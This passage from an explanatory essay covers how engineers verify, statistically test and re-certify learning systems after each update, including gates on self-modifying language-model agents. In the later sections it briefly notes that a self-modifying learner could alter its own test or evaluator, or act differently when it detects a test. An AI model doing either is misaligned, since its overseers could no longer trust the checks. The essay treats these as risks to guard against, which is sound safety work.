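Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases and calculating a bound for each one. If the bound is low enough, the case is finished. If not, the software splits that case again.

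| Case | Highest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3 | 3 | 12 | Split at x₁ = 0 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Finished |
| x₁ ≤ 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Split at x₂ = 0 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Finished |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Finished |

The three finished cases cover every allowed input, so y never exceeds 9. If the requirement had been false, the search would eventually have found an input that violates it, and the engineers could have confirmed the violation by running the network on that input.

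Image networks have thousands of inputs, so tools for them usually split on the units rather than the inputs. In one case the total entering a ReLU is positive and passes through unchanged, and in the other it is negative and the unit outputs zero. The software no longer has to approximate that unit in either case.

### What a proof costs

Checking a network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Cleverer methods avoid most of them in practice, but probably no method can always do so. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for networks with ReLUs, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. In a safety check, the output limits describe a violation, so such an input is a counterexample. NP-completeness means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that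 is fast for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, each variable is true or false, and the aim is to make every clause in a list true. A clause might be "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a few units can calculate

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n only when all of them are true. A fast way to check networks would therefore also be a fast way to solve these puzzles, which are already known to be NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the difficulty remains even for networks with a single layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fills a gap in the earlier argument that counterexamples are easy to check.

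NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and together they replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of weights. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but tests cannot rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

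One property was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The tool took about 5.4 hours to prove this for one network. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool proved it for 41 networks in about 4.6 days altogether, and ran out of time on the other four. (Katz and colleagues caution that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic keep these results from being fully guaranteed.)

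A third check found a situation in which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. The developers planned to correct this by retraining, which would produce a new network, so they would have to recheck whatever they had proved about the old one.

### Reusing the earlier proof

Suppose retraining changes the output of the small network above to y = 2.2h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃. The software can start from the three finished cases in the table instead of from scratch. Their bounds are now 8.6, 6 and 8.4, so it needs three calculations to prove the property, compared with five from scratch. If the weight on h₁ is 2.4 instead of 2.2, the bound for x₁ ≥ 0 rises to 9.2, and the software has to split that case again at x₂ = 0. It then needs five calculations, compared with seven from scratch.

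*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool built on this idea. IVAN also removes splits that did little to improve the bounds in the first proof and prioritises those that helped most. In the paper's small example, checking the changed network took nine bounds with the original method, five when the cases were reused, and three with the full method.

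The tests of IVAN used networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR). The property to be proved was that small changes to the pixels of a given image do not alter the label the network gives it. One kind of update rounded the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, as developers do to make a network faster. A harsher test changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a proof from scratch, so a figure below 1 means it was slower.

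| Network | Units | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, basic | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

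The gains were greatest on difficult properties. The largest speedup was a factor of 43, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On the ACAS Xu networks, IVAN was 9.5 times faster overall after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times faster after 8-bit rounding. But when every weight changed by 10%, it was slower than starting again for four of the five image networks, because the old cases no longer suited the new network.

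This failure wastes time but doesn't make the result less reliable. IVAN recalculates every bound on the new network and takes only the choice of cases from the old one, so a bad choice cannot make it accept an unsafe network. The method therefore suits a robot that learns a little each night, and after a larger change its engineers can run an ordinary proof instead.

Ugare and colleagues also prove a more general version of the 0.2 budget for updates that change only the last layer. The old cases are guaranteed to work if the weight change is no larger than the margin divided by the largest signal that can reach the layer (with a further correction for how the property weights the outputs). A network with strong internal signals has a smaller budget because the same weight change affects the output more.

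Cheng and Yan reuse a different part of the proof, the bounds on the values inside the network. For each layer, the original proof records a set that contains every value the layer can produce. After an update, the software checks whether each new layer still maps the previous layer's recorded set into its own. If the first unit in the small network changed to ReLU(0.9x₁ − 1.9x₂), its highest value would fall from 3 to 2.8, and any later step of the proof that allowed for values up to 3 would still be correct.

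These checks are separate, so many computers can do them at once. If a layer's values leave their recorded set, the software can calculate a larger set and check whether a later layer brings the values back inside the old bounds. In the worst case, no later layer does, and the software has to verify the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car that followed a track using a camera. Its network turned each image into one number, which gave the next point to steer towards. The rechecks after four rounds of retraining took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the time of the original proofs, and the property held every time. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computing effort was smaller.

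The proof also left out the convolutional layers, which turn the image into more abstract features, because the available tools could not handle them. Cheng and Yan kept those layers fixed and verified only the later layers, for any features within the range they had recorded on the track, plus a buffer. The proof therefore covers what the car does with the features it extracts, but not whether those features describe the track correctly.

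The recorded range can also turn out to be too narrow. When the car encountered features outside it, Cheng and Yan enlarged D_in and checked the same network again, which took between 0.16% and 5.3% of the original time. Their small example shows why rechecking can be quick. Raising the upper limit of both inputs from 1 to 1.1 increases the interval bound on y from 12 to 12.4, but a more exact calculation gives a maximum of 6.2, so if the rest of the proof had allowed for values up to 12, it would still hold.

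*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to reuse work between searches on a single network. The method records combinations of ReLU states that one search has proved impossible, so that later searches can skip them. This helps engineers verify many properties of each version, but the records can't be assumed to hold after an update, because a combination that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones.

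### Training inside a certified region

Engineers can also work out in advance which weights are safe and restrict training to those weights. In the two-weight example, they could let each weight move by up to 0.1, so that w₁ stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and w₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The largest possible output is then 1, so no training within these ranges can break the requirement, whatever data the learner uses.

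If training produces weights outside the box, the software moves each one to the nearest allowed value. The unsafe weights (0.7, 0.35) become (0.6, 0.35), which is safe. The weights (0.3, 0.55) become (0.4, 0.4), although they were already safe. This method loses some safe updates, but it avoids having to prove that each update is safe.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate such boxes for neural networks in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They use interval propagation, but vary the weights instead of the inputs, which are fixed examples. The software makes the box as large as it can while checking that no weights inside it would reduce accuracy on the old task below a chosen level. Calculating the bounds takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. When the network has learned several tasks, its weights must stay in the region where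 all the tasks' boxes overlap, so each new task can leave less room for the next.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the two-weight example, the largest box of safe weights allows each weight to vary from −0.5 to 0.5. It contains the current weights (0.5, 0.3) but excludes the safe update (0.6, 0.35), which the much smaller box allowed. In experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the software kept finding larger boxes, but the ones that were best for learning the next task had appeared early in the search.

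Knowing something about the next task helps a great deal. In one experiment, a network that had learned to recognise some digits then had to learn others. With an ordinary box, its accuracy on the new digits averaged 20%. When the software used a few examples of the new digits to choose which weights to leave free, and froze the other 82.5%, the average rose to 73%. However, the results varied widely between runs, and such examples will not be available in advance for a system that acquires unexpected functions.

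The method certified every layer only for the digit network, which had two small convolutional layers and one other. For photographs, it updated only the final part of a larger pretrained network. In the language tests, models from companies such as OpenAI turned each text into a fixed list of numbers, which a single trainable layer used to detect hate speech or judge whether a review was positive. The guarantees cover that layer, and the language models never changed. Interval bounds grow looser with every layer, so in a deep network the safe ranges for the early weights can become too narrow to allow any learning.

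Network designers can reduce this problem during training. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be very weak on ordinary networks, but that suitable training makes them tight. They studied changes to the input, not to the weights, but their result suggests that developers who expect to recheck a network often should train it to be easy to check from the start.

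InterContiNet, an earlier method from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022), began with a large box and shrank it until the accuracy was high enough. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that its boxes tended to collapse to almost nothing and its learning rates had to range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. On two digit tasks, InterContiNet took 70 seconds, their method took 43, and ordinary training without a guarantee took 16.

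These boxes preserve average accuracy on the old task, which is weaker than the requirement y ≤ 1. A network can keep an average accuracy of 95% and still begin to fail on a rare kind of input that the sample barely covered. The average is also estimated from a limited number of examples. By the formula that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, 1,000 examples and 99% confidence require a safety margin of about 4.8 percentage points.

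Other researchers preserve the verified properties themselves. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) proposes attaching a certificate for each property to the network and using it to guide retraining. In experiments on four datasets, models retrained this way kept all their verified properties, whereas existing continual learning methods often lost some.

### When the requirement changes

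All of this automation depends on the requirement staying the same. Suppose the warehouse robot starts to tow a cart and its safe speed falls from 3.6 to 2.6 m/s. The requirement in the two-weight example should now be y ≤ 0.72. The original weights allow an output of 0.8, or about 2.9 m/s, so they are no longer acceptable, even though learning has not changed them. Software that still used the old requirement would approve them and keep approving updates that allow outputs up to y = 1.

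Once someone supplies the new limit, the software can prove or disprove it as easily as before. But the new function may need more than a new limit. Nothing in the model represents the cart swinging out to the side, so the engineers might have to add a sensor, decide what range of readings it can produce, and write a second requirement about turning. The old proof has no D_in or D_out for these additions. Cheng and Yan leave the reuse of proofs under a changing specification to future work.

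Even without a new function, a failed proof may mean that the requirement is wrong. One of the ACAS Xu properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked. The behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, which may not have been "clear of conflict". Software that rejected every failure would have rejected 35 usable networks, but if it could relax requirements by itself, it might also have relaxed a necessary one.

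A true property of the network doesn't always make the whole system safe, either. Katz and colleagues proved what advice the networks give, and suggested combining their method with other work to show that aircraft following the advice would avoid collisions. If the aircraft later turned more slowly than expected, they might collide even though every proof about the advice was still correct.

For many tasks, engineers cannot write an exact requirement. In the annual competition for neural network verification, the organisers give every tool a network and a specification in standard formats (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Nobody can write such a specification for "recognises a pedestrian",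 because it has no exact definition in terms of pixels.

Researchers usually verify local robustness. They take an image with a known label and prove that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than some amount ε. For the basic photograph network in IVAN's tests, ε was 2/255, or two levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A pedestrian who takes one step forward changes many pixels by far more than that, so the proof doesn't cover the next frame of the video.

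A robust network can also be wrong. If it labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, it may make the same mistake when the image is slightly brighter, and a network that labels everything "lamp post" is perfectly robust. Engineers avoid this by proving robustness only around images that the network already labels correctly. They can rerun those proofs automatically after each update, but if the robot moves to a site where people wear unfamiliar protective clothing, someone has to collect and label new images before engineers can run relevant proofs.

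## Can statistical tests clear each change?

Engineers can test whether a system has a property even if they cannot define that property precisely enough to prove it. For example, nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but an observer can see whether a robot stopped for one. After each update, engineers run the new version many times and accept it only if a version with an unacceptable failure rate would be very unlikely to do as well.

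### How many trials an update needs

Suppose the warehouse robot must hit something on fewer than 1 delivery in 10,000. If a version fails with probability p on each delivery, and the deliveries are independent, it completes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The engineers want a version exactly at the limit to have only a small probability α of passing. Setting e^(−np) equal to α gives

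n ≈ ln(1/α)/p

For α = 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the robot must make about 30,000 deliveries without a failure. The engineers can then claim with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

A good version can fail this test. One that hits something half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that does so a tenth as often has a 74% chance. If the engineers permit one failure, they need about 47,400 deliveries, but the chance of passing rises to 92% for the version at a tenth of the limit. They have to choose the test beforehand, because if they start with the short test and extend it to the longer one after a single failure, a version at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a common form of this mistake, in which a team watches a reliability dashboard and releases the system when the number looks good.

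The 95% is how often the test rejects an update whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, not the proportion of accepted updates that are safe. Suppose a learner produces 1,000 updates, of which 900 are bad, with failure rates exactly at the limit, and 100 are good, failing a tenth as often. About 45 of the bad updates and 74 of the good ones pass, so about 38% of the accepted updates are bad.

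### A hundred updates in a row

If 100 successive candidates are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error allowance among the tests. With α = 0.05/100 = 0.0005, the chance that any of the 100 passes is at most 5%. Each candidate then needs about 76,000 failure-free deliveries to pass, only two and a half times the original 30,000, because the number required grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

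If the engineers don't know how many updates there will be, they can give the k-th test an allowance of δ/(k(k + 1)), where δ is the total, because these shares never add up to more than δ. With δ = 5%, the first update needs about 36,900 failure-free deliveries, and the hundredth needs about 122,000. If the robot learns every night, its last update of the first year needs about 148,000. If the warehouse can run only 100,000 trial deliveries for each update, no update after the 32nd can pass, however good it is.

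Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this problem "alpha-death". They propose counting only the bad approvals within a recent window, so that the allowance used for a test can be reused once that test leaves the window. The software can then keep changing, but the guarantee no longer covers its whole life.

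They also simulated a developer whose diagnostic models slowly got worse. The models were judged on sensitivity, the proportion of sick patients they detect, and specificity, the proportion of healthy patients they clear. One approval rule required statistical evidence that each new model beat the current one on one measure and was at most 5 percentage points worse on the other. Each new model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measures swapping each time, so every two approvals lowered both by 1.25 points. Comparing each model only with its predecessor allowed this decline, just as comparing each robot with its predecessor missed the weakening brakes. Rules that compared each candidate with every previously approved version limited the decline.

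### Reusing the test data

So far every candidate has had fresh trials, but developers of a detector would often prefer to test every version on the same labelled images. Suppose a detector whose failure rate is at the limit fails on 3 of 30,000 images, and the developers retrain it until it gets those three right. The next version passes, but its failure rate on new images may hardly have changed.

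The bias is smaller if the developers find out only whether each version passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes the developer's choices as a branching tree. After one result there are two possible next versions, after two results there are four, and T tests involve at most 2ᵀ − 1 possible versions. For 100 tests, applying the Bonferroni correction to the whole tree requires about 723,000 failure-free images, compared with 7.6 million for 100 fresh collections of 76,000.

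The full correction is stricter than necessary, because most branches never occur and successive versions tend to make the same mistakes. Feng, Pennello and colleagues therefore reuse the allowance from updates that pass. If two updates start with 2.5% each and the first passes, the second can use the full 5%, which reduces the number of failure-free trials it needs from 36,900 to 30,000. In their experiments, these procedures controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods did.

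### Algorithms that can return no solution

A learning algorithm can include its own safety test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes such an algorithm for reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The algorithm tests a new policy using data collected under the old one, and adopts it only if the test shows, at a confidence level chosen by the user, that its expected reward is above a chosen baseline.

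Suppose the warehouse robot now takes aisle A for 80% of its deliveries and aisle B for 20%, and a new policy would use each for half. In 10,000 deliveries there were 8 near misses in A and 6 in B. Each near miss in A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each one in B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The new policy's estimated near-miss rate is (8 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5)/10,000 = 0.2%, compared with 0.14% for the old one, so the engineers can reject the new policy without running it.

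The weights multiply across the decisions in a task. Twenty decisions that are each 1.5 times as likely under the new policy give a weight of more than 3,000, so one unusual delivery can dominate the estimate. If the old policy never took an action, its data contain no examples of it to reweight. Engineers can use this method to assess a new choice of aisle, but not to assess towing if the robot has never towed.

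Thomas and colleagues (2019) generalised the idea in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*. They call such methods Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and sets a permitted probability of error, δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a solution with g ≤ 0 must be at least 1 − δ.

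The algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part to search for a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test, and the other to run the test. The test needs fresh data because the best of thousands of candidates probably looks good partly by luck on the data used to select it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". Demonstrations included predicting students' grades with a limit on gender bias, and adjusting insulin doses in a diabetes simulator with a limit on dangerously low blood sugar.

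When the result is "no solution found", a machine already in use normally keeps its current version. This is safe only if the current version is still safe. If the robot's brakes have worn, refusing every update leaves it driving too fast.

### Gates on self-modification

The same tests now appear in research on software that rewrites itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes an early theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test that the new version scores better than the current one on a stated measure. It divides a total error allowance among the tests, as in the nightly robot example, and proves that the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below that total.

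One way to run such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) gives both versions the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time only the new version is right, and halves each time only the old one is right. The gate accepts the update if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run that includes losses. If the new version is no better, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20. That limit holds even if the engineers look at the stake after every problem, so the test avoids the dashboard mistake.

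A simpler rule is to keep any change that raises the score. ZayxShawn compared this rule with PACE on small language models that repeatedly edited their own instructions for solving school mathematics and science problems. When no real improvement was available, the simpler rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were not improvements. One model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost nothing. Its guarantee covers each decision separately, so errors can still add up over a long run.

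Wu, Yin and colleagues tested their own gate on a program that adjusted the precision of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds, with 2,000 runs at each of two error tolerances. At the looser tolerance, a program with no gate kept every change that looked good on eight sample problems, and in 76.5% of runs it accepted at least one that was not an improvement. With the gate, this never happened, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. But the gate needed about nine times as many evaluations, and testing each change at the 5% level, without an overall limit on error, did equally well with fewer evaluations.

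Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, think that limiting the chance of even one error is too strict. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse, the kind of proportion that reached 38% in the example of 1,000 updates. It also corrects for the reuse of test problems. They compared five gates on language model systems that modified their own instructions, memory and workflow. Each combination of three task sets and two language models had five runs of 30 rounds. The table averages the results over the six combinations and shows SGM, the gate from *Statistical Gödel Machines*, with two different statistical tests.

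| Gate | Gain in score (points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Largest fall in score during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The SGM gates made no errors because they approved only three updates between them in the whole experiment. Each combination had only 200 test problems, too few to satisfy such a strict rule. TRUST did well in practice, but its settings guaranteed only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates would lower the score by 10 points or more. That guarantee is too weak for a machine that can injure people.

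All these gates measure average performance, which is a poor substitute for a safety property. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem more directly by separating gains on tasks that the system used to fail from losses on tasks that it used to complete. Suppose a system fails 20% of its tasks, and an update raises its average score on those by 0.5. This adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to its overall score. If its scores on the other 80% change by at most 0.05 on average, they lower the overall score by at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the net gain is at least 0.06. But an update could produce that gain and also introduce a fatal error in 1 task in 10,000. Wu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

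Engineers could use the same methods to test for a specified harm, as the Seldonian algorithms do, but they would still have to stop the learner from altering the test. Wu, Yin and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error allowance in a protected layer that no update may alter. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that most published guarantees assume that the data and evaluators do not depend on the learner, whereas a self-modifying system may produce both. The guarantee then no longer applies, although its conclusion may still be true. Sengupta builds on the SGM gate and reports that his system solved 4 or 5 more of 52 programming tasks with two strong models. However, he left that gate out of the live tests because it took too long.

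### When evidence about the old version counts

Thirty thousand new trials seem excessive if the old version has made a million deliveries and the update is small. Whether the old record is evidence of the new version's safety depends on what connects the two versions.

For a detector, engineers can run both versions on the same images and look for disagreements. Wherever they agree, the new version can fail only where the old one fails. If d is the proportion of images on which they disagree, and q is the new version's failure rate on those images, then

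new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d × q

Suppose the old version's failure rate is known to be below 1 in 20,000, the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the two versions disagree on 1 image in 1,000. The new version then meets the limit if it fails on fewer than 5% of the disagreements. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60 disagreements in which the new version never fails. The software has to process about 60,000 images to find them, but people need to label only 60. A full calculation would also allow for uncertainty in the disagreement rate and the old failure rate. The method is less useful for a controller, because recordings of the old version do not show what would have happened after a different action.

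Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers count other kinds of evidence, including their own judgement. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which few engineers could justify. In the conservative version, which Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Of all the complete distributions that fit this belief, the analysis then uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

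Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the larger rate that the system must stay below. The most pessimistic distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at p. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the system meets the limit is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With ε = 1 in 100,000 and p = 1 in 10,000, an assessor who starts 90% sure reaches 95% after about 8,300 failure-free trials. One who starts 50% sure needs 32,700, and one who starts 10% sure needs 57,100. An assessor with a weak prior belief can therefore need more trials than the classical test, which uses no prior belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives pessimistic estimates of a related quantity, the probability that software will run without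 failure in future.

Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old robot fails at most once in 100,000 deliveries, and 90% sure that the update has made it no worse. The assessor can be at least 85% sure of both, so the new version needs about 13,400 failure-free trials. Even certainty about the old version would reduce this only to 8,300, because the doubt about the update would remain. A long record cannot make up for a poor understanding of the change. With towing, the assessor would have little reason to be 90% sure that the update has made the robot no worse.

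Zhao and colleagues limit their framework to networks that stay fixed in use. They note that the standard theorems assume that neither the system nor its environment changes. They suggest that a version with separate but linked beliefs about the rates before and after a change could eventually support online learning.

### Harms too rare to test for

The number of trials is manageable for a limit of 1 in 10,000 but not for the 10⁻⁹ per flying hour that Harper explained, for which the formula gives 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that a Bayesian analysis doesn't remove the problem. If an assessor starts with no preference among failure rates and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). When s = t this is one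 half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000, unless the assessor has other reasons to trust it. They concluded that testing before use cannot support claims as strong as 10⁻⁹.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. In the United States, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years, and it would have to start again after an update unless some of the old evidence still counted.

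A large fleet can gather evidence much faster. A million cars driving 30 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in just over nine days. But those would be ordinary journeys with people aboard, and if the new version were exactly at the limit, about three people would be expected to die during the test. The evidence would also arrive only after the update was installed, so it could reveal a mistake but couldn't help decide whether to install the update.

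Less testing is needed if a separate protection system must also fail before anyone is hurt. Suppose the limit is one injury in 10 million hours, and the protection system fails once in 1,000 demands. The learned controller may then place a demand on it once in 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours of testing without a demand would confirm that it does so no more often. As with a learner and its checker, this calculation assumes that the two fail independently, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a difficult situation is likely to make both fail.

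### What the trials have to be like

Every calculation here assumes that the trials match the conditions of real use. Suppose 1 delivery in 100 happens at night, and the robot hits something on 2% of night deliveries but never during the day. It fails on 1 delivery in 5,000, which is twice the limit, but it would pass any number of daytime trials. The assumption also fails if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the environment changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for repeated updates control the error rate only if the distribution of the data stays the same.

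Thirty thousand deliveries past the same shelves and the same three workers also provide less evidence than 30,000 independent deliveries. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extend conservative Bayesian methods to trials that may not be independent.

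Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. If observers miss half of the robot's collisions, 30,000 deliveries with no recorded collisions support an upper limit of only 1 collision in 5,000 deliveries. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a harder case, a blood test for the early detection of cancer. Its developers judge it by whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months, so results for a new version might take years. The blood test may also change what the doctor looks for, and so affect the diagnosis used to check the test.

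Finally, engineers count only the harms they have already named. If they had not listed collisions with the cart, the towing robot could finish all 30,000 deliveries with no recorded harms even though its cart kept hitting people.

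## Which parts of a safety case can be updated automatically, and what is left to people?

The evidence in a safety case is easier to update automatically than the argument built on it. Software can rerun a test or a proof and put the new result into the document. If the warehouse robot's measured braking rate falls from 2 to 1.9 m/s², software can replace the figure and recalculate the speed limit. Detecting that a swinging cart needs a new branch of the argument is much harder to automate. Several research groups have therefore proposed that software should update the evidence while people judge what it means.

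*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) gives a reason to treat evidence and argument differently. According to the paper, the argument in a traditional safety case should seldom change, and if engineers have to rewrite it because of something that happened in service, it was invalid from the start. This seems right for a machine that has stayed the same. But if a robot has learned to tow since its approval, the old argument may have been valid for the robot that the engineers examined.

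### Moving part of the approval into service

In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) suggested certifying adaptive systems partly while they run, because engineers cannot anticipate at design time everything the systems will encounter.

In Rushby's later proposal for runtime certification, the properties to monitor come from the safety case. He expects little benefit from monitoring the detailed requirements of aircraft software, because certified software nearly always meets them. He would monitor the assumptions and the high-level safety claims instead. He also suggests recording how the software behaves during testing and raising an alarm if its behaviour in service differs. Such an alarm can reveal a problem that nobody has identified, but a harmless situation that the tests didn't cover may also trigger it.

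This anomaly alarm is awkward to use on a learning system, whose behaviour is supposed to change. The engineers would have to record normal behaviour again after each accepted update, and any dangerous behaviour in the accepted version would then count as normal.

Software can sometimes choose a response without knowing exactly what is wrong. Rushby points out that there are only four possible responses to a jet engine problem: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher. The diagnosis only needs to be precise enough to choose among them. He doubts that the approval itself should be fully mechanised.

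*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) extends the idea from monitoring the system to updating the safety case. In a dynamic safety case, data from use change some of the evidence and the confidence in some of the claims. Suppose the warehouse robot's safety case assumes that people step into its path once in 100 deliveries. Software can count how often they do, and lower the confidence assigned to the collision claim if the rate rises to once in 20. The aim is to act on such trends before anyone gets hurt. *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2019) proposes using machine learning to produce some of the new evidence, which again creates the risk that the checker makes the same mistakes as the learner.

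Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) built a working system of this kind, called ENTRUST, which they describe in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*. It is for self-adaptive software, which changes its own settings when its parts or surroundings change. One of their two test cases was an unmanned underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the sea. In every 10 metres, the vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules to take them. It can switch each sensor on or off and travel at any of 21 speeds. Seven combinations of sensors have at least one switched on, so there are 7 × 21 = 147 configurations.

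At first, two of the sensors take four measurements a second each, and the vehicle moves at 2.8 m/s. Then one of them slows to one measurement a second. The vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so it now takes only 18 measurements over that distance, of which about 13 are accurate enough. The controller calculates which of the 147 configurations would meet the requirements and picks the best of those using a formula that weighs energy against speed. It switches on the third sensor, switches off the slow one and speeds up to 3.2 m/s. It then fills the gaps in a half-finished safety argument with the calculations that justify its choice.

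If the controller finds no acceptable configuration within two seconds, it stops the vehicle. Calinescu and colleagues proved this for a model of the controller before running the system. In their simulations, the whole search took less than 1.5 seconds, or under 10 milliseconds per configuration. Six sensors would give 63 × 21 = 1,323 configurations, and at 10 milliseconds each the search would take about 13 seconds, so the vehicle would have to stop and wait. Calinescu and colleagues consider this version suitable for hundreds of configurations and suggest faster algorithms for larger numbers.

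The table lists how each of these methods divides the work.

| Method | What people settle in advance | What software does in use |
|---|---|---|
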